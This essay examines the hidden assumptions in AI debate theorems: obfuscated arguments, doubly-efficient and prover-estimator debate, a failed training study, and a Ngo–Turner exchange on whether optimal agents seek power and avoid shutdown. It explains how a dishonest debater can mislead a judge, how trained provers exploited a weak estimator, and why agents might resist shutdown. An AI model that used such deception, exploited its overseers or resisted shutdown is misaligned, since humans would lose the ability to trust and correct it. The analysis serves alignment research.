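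*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, shows that estimates would not be enough for the honest debater to win. Suppose both debaters know the exact total but can only estimate the counts for large parts of the range. The liar claims 16 too many and splits the excess evenly between the two halves in each round, so that the false counts always look plausible. The honest debater has to guess which half to challenge. After four rounds the disputed range contains an excess of about one, and from then on each guess has an even chance of picking the half without the error. If it takes ten more rounds to reach a range small enough to count exactly, that range will contain the error only about one time in a thousand.

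The honest debater always wins the debate about 10¹⁰⁰ under optimal play, but if we drop that assumption and keep the same rules and judge, she can't even state the right answer. Optimal play is therefore the carrying hypothesis when someone cites the theorem to show that debate will make powerful AI systems tell the truth.

### The original paper's cautions

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only", and don't expect any practical machine-learning system to solve all of PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, in principle, the abilities of the AI systems and the quality of their training limit what debate can achieve, rather than the judge. Their abstract includes the condition "with optimal play", but their slogan "DEBATE = PSPACE" omits it.

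They also state that no practical system can play optimally, so approximately optimal play is what matters. They hope that debaters close to the optimum would try to be honest, sometimes missing arguments but not setting out to mislead. This is the bridge claim, and they call the case for it "far from a solid argument". Even if honest play were feasible, training might not lead to it. For example, two honest debaters might gradually forget how to expose lies, and then one could start lying again and win for a while.

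In one of their examples, the protocol becomes useless while the theorem remains true. Debaters can argue about a long simulation by halving it, just as they halve the range of primes, until they disagree about a single step. But if each step involves chance, a liar can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible and the overall result is very improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues think practical systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, especially if small changes in the simulation have large effects later.

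Their theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. They worry that people may believe a false statement because it suits their existing views, and that no argument will change their minds. For questions about ethics or politics, this assumption could be as controversial as the assumption of optimal play. In the prime-counting example it is fairly modest, since the judge only has to do addition and test one number.

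In 2018, AI systems couldn't yet hold a serious debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and the judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the judge saw six randomly chosen pixels, it was 59.4 percent accurate. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it picked the honest side 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

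Instead of learning how to argue, the debaters ran 10,000 trial continuations for every move and could check the judge's verdict on each. This kind of search comes reasonably close to optimal play in a six-move game, but not in a debate about a power station. The experiment therefore tested whether honesty has an advantage when the carrying hypothesis roughly holds, and found that honesty does have one in this game.

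### Debates that fail under optimal play

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) is an early examination of the other assumptions. In its main model, the world is a list of features, and each statement in the debate truthfully reveals one of them. The judge updates her beliefs correctly after every statement but hears only N statements from each side. Both debaters know everything and play optimally.

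If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater wins because they can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on one more, the judge's error can reach its maximum in the worst case and half of that on average.

Suppose the question is whether an odd number of eleven people voted yes, and each debater may open ten ballots. The honest debater opens ten, and the liar leaves the last one closed. That ballot is as likely to change the answer as not, so the judge is left at 50 percent after seeing ten of the eleven ballots. Kovařík and Carey also describe questions that are unfair to one side. To prove that all eleven parts of a machine work, the honest debater has to show every part, while the liar only has to talk about something else. A liar can sometimes also stall by revealing a problem that sounds serious, which the honest debater then has to spend a turn rebutting.

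These failures come from restricting what the debaters may say. If they could make claims about whole groups of ballots, as in the prime-counting debate, the liar would have to say how many yes votes were in each half of the pile. The judge would then need to open only one ballot, after about four rounds. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to debate's success.

Their results show that even with optimal play, debates need enough time and a rich enough language. But they assume optimal play throughout and leave weaker debaters to later work, so they don't test the assumption that carries the conclusion.

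### Debates about physics

The OpenAI group that included Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people instead of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one of them wrong, before a judge who didn't understand it. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The group wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

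The first debates allowed free conversation, and they didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The liar could pretend not to understand a question, or change the subject whenever the discussion reached a weak point. So Barnes and colleagues made the debaters choose one disputed claim at a time and argue only about that claim, as in the prime-counting debate.

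Liars then took advantage of ambiguous words. In a small practice debate, the liar claimed that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". If "between" excludes 5, the claim is false, because the only such prime is 7. If it includes 5, the argument counts 5 twice. A liar who hasn't said which she means can choose whichever reading supports the step being challenged.

To prevent this, the group introduced *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate later examined, so it can't adapt its answer. The group also proved that cross-examination extends the theorem from PSPACE to the class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Like the original, the stronger theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing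 power.

The next difficulty was that an honest debater could be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. In a practice debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She was confident that, ignoring friction, both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the liar, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one squirts further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

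### The obfuscated-arguments problem

An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong because they know its conclusion is false. A few of its steps are flawed, perhaps only one, but neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that liars could produce such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and called this the *obfuscated-arguments problem*.

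A liar can build such an argument without understanding the subject any better than her opponent does. She picks a smaller claim that would support her answer and that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the smaller claim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends each of those two claims in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic, in which the liar has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, the second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. The honest debater therefore knows that exactly one assertion is false, but can't tell which. The liar then supports each assertion with two more, using new statements that neither debater can settle. There are now four assertions, again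 with exactly one false, and after ten rounds in all there are 1,024.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, an honest debater who picks a step at random for the judge to check will find the flaw one time in 1,000. In the other 999 cases, the judge sees her object to a correct step, which makes her look like the one who is lying.

The honest debater could instead tell the judge that the argument contains a mistake she can't locate herself. But a liar can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. If the judge accepts every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, liars can win with obfuscated arguments. If the judge rejects every long argument that an opponent claims is flawed, liars can defeat honest debaters just by making that claim.

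Checking steps at random hardly helps her distinguish the two cases. Suppose she starts out thinking that a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw. Finding that one step is correct raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50 percent to 50.025 percent. After 500 correct steps it is still only 67 percent, and to exceed 90 percent she has to check nearly 900. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check that many steps doesn't need a complicated debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

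Random checks do work for some arguments. If an argument is short, the judge can check all of it. If it is robust, meaning its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong, a small sample is enough. For example, if the conclusion could fail only if 100 of the 1,000 steps were flawed, 20 random checks would find a flaw about 88 percent of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have neither kind of argument.

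They looked for a feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but the obvious candidates failed because honest arguments can also be long, depend on every step, and differ from the reasoning that led the debater to her answer. An expert may answer a physics question quickly from experience but have to build a much longer argument for someone without that experience. Two honest arguments that the group partly wrote out already had about 20 to 30 claims with less than half of the structure filled in. To favour the honest side on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

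A commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried about how the honest debater would win that debate. An expert may find an argument suspicious because it takes an approach that usually gets messy, and she can't easily prove that to a layperson.

### Why the theorem survives

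The problem doesn't refute the PSPACE theorem. A debater with unlimited computing power could work out whether A is true, which would tell her which of the first two assertions to attack. If she did this in every round, she would find the false step among the 1,024 after ten rounds. A debater who has to guess each time would find it with probability 1/1,024. The two cases differ only in what the honest debater can compute, so comparing them tests the carrying hypothesis directly.

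Factoring is a case where the missing computation is known to be hard in practice. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. Suppose a liar says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into many intervals, and claims of each interval that it contains no factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), which gives a more formal account of the problem, notes that at most two of these claims are false. To find a false one, the honest debater might have to search every interval. If she had a quick way to tell which claim was false, she could use it repeatedly to factor the number.

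Barnes and Christiano don't think this lie would succeed, since the honest debater could probably explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Then the judge wouldn't expect her to find the factor. They were more worried about the physics arguments because nothing so obvious distinguished the honest ones from the dishonest ones.

Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail where optimal play is infeasible. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose. This matters because a failure confined to cryptographic puzzles would be easy to tolerate. The evidence is limited, since the examples came from one group working on one kind of physics problem. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that the group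 hadn't tested this systematically.

### The hopes that it undermined

The group had hoped that AI debaters, though their computing power would be limited, might learn efficient ways of thinking about problems whose human-readable arguments were far too long to write out. A debater could then use its understanding to find the part that mattered and explain only that part to the judge. Barnes and Christiano now call this hope "overly optimistic". A system can understand a subject well enough to know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the flaw in someone else's argument for it.

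The discovery also affects an example from the original paper, in which two debaters discuss a proof thousands of pages long and one says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1,729. The judge has never seen this kind of mathematics, but can follow the dispute down to a single logical step. Irving and colleagues worried about whether the judge would understand that step. The example also assumes that the honest debater can identify the first mistake, which she can't do in an obfuscated argument.

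Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the judge may use random choices to check the proposed solution and has a small chance of error. In practice, this restricts debate to arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full. Debate could still help with those, because they may be too long for an unaided person to follow. But the PSPACE and NEXP results had made it seem that debate could verify arguments too long for anyone to write down.

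Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, which is roughly what later debate protocols attempt. Or they could look for a reason to trust what a model has learned from its training data without checking each conclusion through debate.

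## Finding the new assumptions in the repaired debate theorems

The sixth step is to find what a repaired theorem assumes in place of the disputed hypothesis, and ask whether the new assumption is any easier to believe. Two later debate protocols no longer need an honest debater who plays optimally no matter how much computation that takes. One makes the debaters write out their arguments in full, and the other changes what the opponent of a long argument has to do.

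### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits what the honest debater has to compute. It models a task as a list of ordinary-language instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Some steps follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and others need a human judgment, such as whether a sentence in a contract is ambiguous. A debate is *doubly efficient* if the honest debater can win in a feasible amount of time and the judge needs much less. The honest debater must win even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

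Their simplest protocol for such tasks uses cross-examination and has three moves:

1. One debater carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. The other debater points to a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and whatever it depends on, asks a person if the step needs a human judgment, and decides.

By Theorem 5.3, the honest debaters need time proportional to T log T, which is little more than T, the time it takes to carry out the instructions once. The judge's time grows only with log T and the length of the question put to a person. The protocol needs only one human judgment, however long the task is.

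An obfuscated argument fails here because the honest debater can check each written step against the ones before it and identify the faulty one. A dishonest debater who claims RSA-2048 is prime would have to write out the whole search for factors, which takes far more steps than anyone could write.

The new hypothesis is that a complete argument exists, that people could check it if they had enough time, and that the honest debater can write it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation. It excludes the debate about primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, where the honest debater needed about 10⁵⁰ steps, and an expert's well-founded hunch that she can't spell out. So this hypothesis carries the conclusion if someone cites the theorem to show that people can supervise reasoning too long for anyone to write. For a contract or a large program, it is much easier to believe than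 the assumption of optimal play.

When the debater has to propose a solution as well as defend it, another assumption is needed: that the debater can find one. Theorem 7.1 gives the honest debater the solution as an input, and the running time covers only the defence. If a company asks for a better battery, the theorem bounds the time an honest system would need to defend a good design, but it doesn't show that the system could find one.

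The debaters must also know what people would say about each step. In the model, they can obtain the same human judgments as the judge can. This access represents what an AI system has learned about people in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what the systems know, and they leave open whether approximate knowledge would be enough.

### When people's judgments vary

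Real people disagree, so a second version treats each human judgment as random. In one example, a researcher wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A round about one study might go like this:

1. The first debater says that a rater would find a flaw with probability 0.75.
2. A separate copy of each debater picks a number between 0 and 1, say 0.83 and 0.41. The numbers add up to 1.24, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.24. Because 0.24 is below 0.75, the debate continues as if a rater had found a flaw.
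3. The second debater either accepts the step or stops the debate. If it stops the debate, the judge asks many raters about the study. The first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 0.75.

Irving and colleagues noticed that a liar could choose convenient outcomes for random steps in the original protocol. Adding the two numbers prevents this, because the result is random as long as one of the numbers is honestly chosen at random.

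The theorem for this version also requires the task to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if the probability of each human judgment changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. Under this condition, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The honest debaters need time proportional to K²T log T, and the judge needs a number of human judgments proportional to K².

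The condition is necessary because small errors add up. Suppose a conclusion requires 10,000 nearly certain judgments to all be "yes". Lowering the probability of each by 0.0001 lowers the probability of the conclusion by about 0.63. K is then about 10,000 and K² is 100 million, so having people check all 10,000 steps would take less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and that the most interesting case is when K doesn't grow at all.

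Even then, the number of judgments can be large, because "constant" in the theorem means only that the number doesn't grow with the task. In the protocol as they wrote it, with K = 1, the judge tests whether the debater's probability is accurate to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million human judgments. A more careful analysis might show that far fewer are enough. They also checked a version of the theorem by computer, with different constants.

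### Estimating instead of attacking

If debaters must write everything down, they can no longer go straight to the disputed part of an argument too long to write, which was an attraction of the original protocol. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep this advantage without letting liars win by obfuscation. In their protocol, the opponent only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false one.

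A *prover* makes the argument and an *estimator* assigns the probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, taking account of how they depend on one another.
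4. The protocol draws a true-or-false result for each subclaim from those probabilities, and works out what the results imply for the original claim.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from the second move.
6. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

In round k, the prover's payoff is

rᵏ × a × (m − p),

where p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and m is 1 if the draw (or the human) supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The number a is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator's payoff is the same amount with the opposite sign. Rounds count down to zero and r is less than 1, so mistakes cost more in later rounds. At the start, the prover can also earn a small reward of r^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. It gets this if a draw from the estimator's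 first probability matches its own answer.

Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator assigns probability 0 to the claim, 0.9 to each subclaim, and 1 to exactly one subclaim being false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. If it picks a subclaim and challenges 0.9 as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages zero. Challenging 0.9 as too high also averages zero. To win, the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, and it has no more information than the estimator does.

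### What the theorem promises

The main theorem has two halves, and each makes a different assumption about the prover's argument.

*Soundness* covers every prover, honest or not. Whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator strategy keeps its average payoff to at most

(the fraction of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors about its subclaims, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. This half holds even if the subclaims are impossibly hard.

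*Completeness* guarantees that an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, but only if its argument is *provable* and *stable*. An argument is provable if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and stable if its sensitivity is at most ρ.

With ρ = 2 and five levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. A prover that is right on 90 percent of questions earns at most about 0.0141 plus η. The honest prover therefore earns more as long as η is less than about 0.0015. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove a result about equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. If the two conditions hold for nearly all questions, the prover answers nearly all of them correctly.

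The provability condition alone excludes many cases. In the physics debates, Barnes was fairly sure of some answers from general principles but could not settle every claim that an argument for them might raise. An honest prover in that position is not guaranteed any reward.

### Stable and fragile arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the estimator's probability for each subclaim leads to an error of at most ρε in the implied probability of the conclusion, however the estimator's errors are correlated. Each error is the distance from the true value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

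Here are three arguments, each with ten subclaims:

| Argument | Largest error in the conclusion if each subclaim is off by at most 0.1 | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that needs all ten lemmas, all of them true | 1 | 10 |
| A review that needs at least six of ten studies to be sound, when all ten are | 0.2 | 2 |
| A refutation of a proof by identifying its one false lemma | 0.1 | 1 |

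The proof is fragile because the estimator can assign probability 1 to the claim that exactly one of the ten lemmas is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each lemma then has a 0.9 probability of being true, which is only 0.1 too low, but the probability that the whole proof is correct is 0 instead of 1.

The review's conclusion changes only if at least five of its studies fail. If each study fails with probability 0.1, the average number of failures is one, so five or more fail with probability at most 0.2. The refutation is the most stable of the three, because its conclusion changes only if the estimator is wrong about the one false lemma.

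The payoffs have to grow from level to level to compensate for this sensitivity. An estimator that denies the ten-lemma proof makes an error of 1 about the conclusion but only 0.1 about any lemma. Honesty is the better strategy only if an error about a lemma is penalized at least ten times as much as an error of the same size about the conclusion, so r has to be 1/10. For the review, r can be 1/2.

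The difference becomes large over several levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρᵈ. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, ρᵈ is 2⁵ = 32 for arguments like the review and 10⁵ = 100,000 for arguments like the proof. An opponent who picked subclaims at random in the old protocol would also find a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates, so the new protocol gives no better training signal than guessing when an argument is fully fragile.

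Dividing a proof into smaller pieces doesn't avoid this. If the prover repeatedly halves a proof of 1,024 steps until it reaches single steps, each division has a ρ of only 2. But this takes ten divisions, and the ten factors of 2 multiply to 1,024, the number of steps in the original proof. A low ρ helps only if each level also divides the argument into many more parts than ρ.

The definition changed between versions of the paper, which shows how much can depend on the wording of a hypothesis. The original version measured the estimator's error about each subclaim given the results for the earlier ones. Suppose the estimator assigns a 10 percent chance to all ten studies being unsound together. Its overall probability for each study is off by only 0.1. But once the first study turns out to be unsound, the estimator assigns a probability of 1 to the second being unsound too, and that probability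 is off by 1, so the original definition didn't count this as a small error. If the error can be at most 0.1 at every step, five or more studies fail at most 0.16 percent of the time, so the review seems to shrink an error of 0.1 almost to nothing. A later revision uses the overall probabilities, and then the same error can double.

### Which questions have stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that stability is a natural requirement for judging messy evidence. Scientists who combine many studies often drop them one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, and distrust it if it does. For a change to a computer program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the prover supply overlapping tests, so that the case for the program still holds if one test proves weak.

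Mathematical proofs usually fail the condition, since one false lemma can ruin them. So do many questions where a small detail has large effects. The 2023 paper mentions governments and companies that lost millions because of misplaced commas in laws and contracts, and a claim that a contract contains no such error depends on every line. Similarly, overlapping tests can support the claim that a program usually works, but not that it has no security hole, because an attacker needs only one case that the tests missed.

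The authors hope that questions will fall into two groups: those whose answers depend on every step being exactly right, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Debaters could then write machine-checkable proofs for the precise claims and use the new protocol for the rest. But the authors don't show that important questions divide this way. Whether an AI system's plan is safe, for example, might depend on both noisy evidence about people and a long list of conditions that must all hold.

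They say that if an argument isn't stable, the protocol becomes less useful but no less safe, because soundness doesn't require stability. That is true of the theorem, since a dishonest prover still can't get much reward against a good enough estimator. But an honest prover might not either, so training would no longer reward the truth on questions whose arguments aren't stable.

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the forum post that introduced the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The example of the proof supports her, because the theorem protects the estimator from an obfuscated argument but does little to help an honest prover whose argument is just as long and fragile.

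### Making an argument stable by voting

The original version of the paper also offered a way to make fragile arguments stable. For each claim, the prover supplies many independent pieces of evidence instead of one, and the majority decides. In the review of ten studies, the figure would again be 0.16 percent if the studies were independent.

If all ten studies used the same dataset, and that dataset is bad with probability 0.1, then all ten are unsound together 10 percent of the time. Counting the studies wouldn't reveal the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't check for independence, that someone has to establish it another way, and that safety then depends on it. So a user who adopts voting to satisfy a condition needed only for usefulness also has to assume independence, which is needed for safety.

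*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, tries to formalize this difficulty, which its author says Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already raised. The author also warns that no specialist in debate has checked the post. But the basic objection doesn't depend on the details. Studies often share data, methods and mistaken assumptions, and an AI system that produces all the evidence itself could easily repeat one error ten times.

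### How little the judge must read

Another way to improve the original theorem is to reduce the judge's work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate and its question the judge must inspect. They prove that for any problem that debate can decide, this number grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

They use cross-examination again. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. One of them then writes down the result of every elementary operation in the judge's calculation, and the other points to one operation. The judge checks that operation's result against its two inputs and decides. If the calculation has m operations, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. For a trillion operations that is about 43 bits, almost all of which identify the operation to check.

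The judge can't do much better. If the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n bits, and letting the judge choose bits at random saves at most about three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also explain why it would be hard to prove a much higher minimum. Proving that some problem with a feasible solution requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that any circuit for it needs at least 8n elementary operations. The best bound anyone has proved for such problems is about 5n.

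They write in their conclusion that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum they prove for questions that depend on every bit. The number they can guarantee to be sufficient depends on the length of the judge's calculation, as in the 43-bit example.

The result leaves out most of the work in a debate. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the conclusion still depends on optimal play. It doesn't count how much they write, and in the example someone has to write down a trillion results. It also assumes that the final check is simple and that the judge always gets it right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and questions about human values among the open problems. So the theorem supports the claim that reading need not be the bottleneck, but not that debate as a whole takes little work.

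### The hypotheses side by side

| Result | What the honest side must do | What the argument must be like | What human judgment must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate theorem (2018) | Play optimally | Any problem in PSPACE | Always right on the final check |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Write or check a complete argument, and predict human judgments | Short enough to write in full, and K-Lipschitz if judgments are random | Right on average, for each question |
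| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | The prover answers every subclaim, and the estimator gives probabilities that the prover can't fault | Stable, with few subclaims at each level | Right on the last subclaim |
| Limits on what the judge reads (2026) | Play optimally | Any problem in PSPACE | Always right on one elementary step |

No row covers how to obtain an AI system that plays the honest strategy, and every row takes human judgment as the standard of truth. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) discuss both matters in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, where they outline how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They say the case needs an absence of obfuscated arguments, rely on the new protocol to supply it, and note that the protocol needs stability. They list good human input separately, as an assumption. They hope that a remaining part of the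 problem can be treated as ordinary reward optimisation, which may be easier than defining "scheming" well enough to detect and prevent it.

Listing the claims separately is useful because different evidence bears on each. For instance, doubly-efficient debate models human judgments as random, which allows for people disagreeing but not for people sharing a mistake. If 75 percent of raters wrongly think that a study is flawed, the honest answer in the caffeine debate is still 0.75, because the protocol rewards debaters for predicting what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open whether their theorems can be extended to a judge who is wrong about some questions. Finding out how often people share such mistakes requires studying people.

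### Whether training finds the honest strategy

Prover-estimator debate is safe only if the estimator is good enough. The theorem establishes that a suitable estimator exists for each prover. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities wherever the prover could use a test to tell them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, so the finished estimator's size is too. But each correction requires knowing the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that the procedure "cannot be run", so training has to find the estimator in some other way.

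The limit on size is also looser than the phrase "comparable to their opponent" suggests. In the revised proof, it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion. The limit still defeats obfuscation because it doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are.

The paper suggests that developers could tell whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, since a prover that often lies can't earn as much as an honest one. This check works only if the estimator is close to the best response, because a dishonest prover might also earn a high payoff against a weak estimator. So if someone cites the theorem as evidence that a trained system will be honest, the hypothesis that carries the conclusion is that training produces a strong estimator.

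Earlier experiments on debate mostly used language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in the experiments published up to 2024. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on the prover-estimator protocol, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They initialized both the prover and the estimator from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

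Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator trained every round to match the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. The prover trained by reinforcement learning only every fifth round, so that it would usually face an estimator that had already adapted to it, as the theory recommends. The baselines were a single model that answered directly and a conventional debate in which a challenger chose which subclaim to attack.

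Guan and Hou report that the protocol consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The systems learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that training by small adjustments can fail to reach an equilibrium that rewards honesty. They also argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but an experiment with models this small can't establish that, because a stronger estimator might have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

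Their scoring also made some estimators seem perfectly accurate in runs without training, because they hadn't given a valid probability and so received no penalty. Guan and Hou describe the theorem as giving a dishonest prover a negative expected reward, but it proves only that a prover who is always wrong earns at most η.

In the experiment, the estimator received verdicts on individual subclaims. This made its task easier than in real use, because people couldn't provide those verdicts for work they can't check. But the training rewarded accurate probabilities in general, while the theorem needs probabilities that this particular prover can't exploit. Suppose half the subclaims are true and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.5. Its probabilities are right on average, but a prover that knows which subclaims are true gains 0.5 each time it picks one and says whether the estimate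 is too high or too low.

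## Deciding what a theorem may be used for

The last step of the examination is to decide which uses a theorem can support and to word the citation accordingly. For example, Guan and Hou's failed training runs count against citing the prover-estimator debate theorem as evidence that a trained system will be honest. A writer can still cite the theorem to show only that a debate protocol can, in principle, stop liars from winning by obfuscation.

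### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

People often defend an unrealistic hypothesis as a useful first approximation. After the first version of the power-seeking paper appeared in 2019, its lead author, Alexander Turner, argued about this with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in the comments on one of Ngo's forum posts.

Ngo's post questioned the argument that "most" utility functions lead to agents that seek things like power, because "most" depends on how one counts the functions. An agent that takes some of its actions at random will eventually act against any simple utility function an observer proposes. Only a very complicated function can describe such an agent as a maximiser, so a count that includes complicated functions also includes many agents that aren't pursuing anything.

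Turner agreed that power-seeking might not follow for utility functions over whole histories of the universe. But he claimed that it does follow for most reward functions, because they have more structure. Rewards usually add up over time, so an agent that finds a way to earn them can keep using it, and has a reason to keep itself safe while it does.

Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A system that could already make long-term plans but had no goals would probably come to seek power if developers trained it on a random reward function. But a neural network that starts from random settings would probably get stuck early on and never form the concept of a goal. Turner accepted this and said he should have made clear that he was mostly discussing optimal policies.

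Ngo then argued that thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided. For humans, the optimal policy would be the arrangement of neurons that maximised reproductive success. Someone with that brain would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, so describing it doesn't help us predict what real people do.

Turner disagreed. He wrote that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, though he conceded in a footnote that the proofs cover only simple versions that nobody uses for serious work. He thought that anyone who considers a design unsafe at the optimum but safe in practice needs a strong explanation. He also argued that optimal behaviour is the natural place to start because it is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour.

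Ngo answered that people can understand imperfect agents without knowing the optimum. He knew almost nothing about the best way to play the computer game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

Turner compared the dispute to one person working out how a spherical cow would roll downhill while another objects that real cows aren't spheres. He thought it was better to start with the sphere and then consider which differences from real cows matter enough to model. He called power-seeking by optimal agents a "relaxed problem", meaning an easier version to solve first.

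Ngo replied that some simplified models, such as behaviourism, leave people understanding less than they did before. He thought optimal policies were a different phenomenon from skill, and that the two look alike only in very simple cases. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player can avoid losing by looking up each position in a list of a few thousand. Nobody could compile such a list for Go, and a strong Go player does something else. Ngo called this kind of optimal policy a "cheat sheet" and compared it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. In his version of the spherical-cow analogy, the modeller could make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight. The model then seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill, when it actually predicted that the bottom of the hill would fall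 into a black hole.

Turner tried to separate good uses of the theory from bad ones. Suppose the laws of physics would make an agent godlike if it performed some convoluted series of actions. Performing them would be optimal for most goals, but that is no reason to expect a real agent to discover them. Most optimal agents also avoid shutdown, if the model represents it as a single terminal state. Turner thought this case was different because people can already see that staying on serves most goals better, so a superintelligent agent could see it too, even if it wasn't optimal.

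He acknowledged that "it might seem like I'm assuming the consequent here," but denied that he was. In his view, the theorems first establish that most goals do better if the agent avoids shutdown, which leaves only the question of whether a reasonably intelligent agent would realise this. He was right that the argument isn't circular, but he described the remaining question too narrowly, because an agent could realise that most goals favour staying on and still have one that doesn't. His argument also assumed that there is one shutdown state and that the reward function is drawn uniformly at random.

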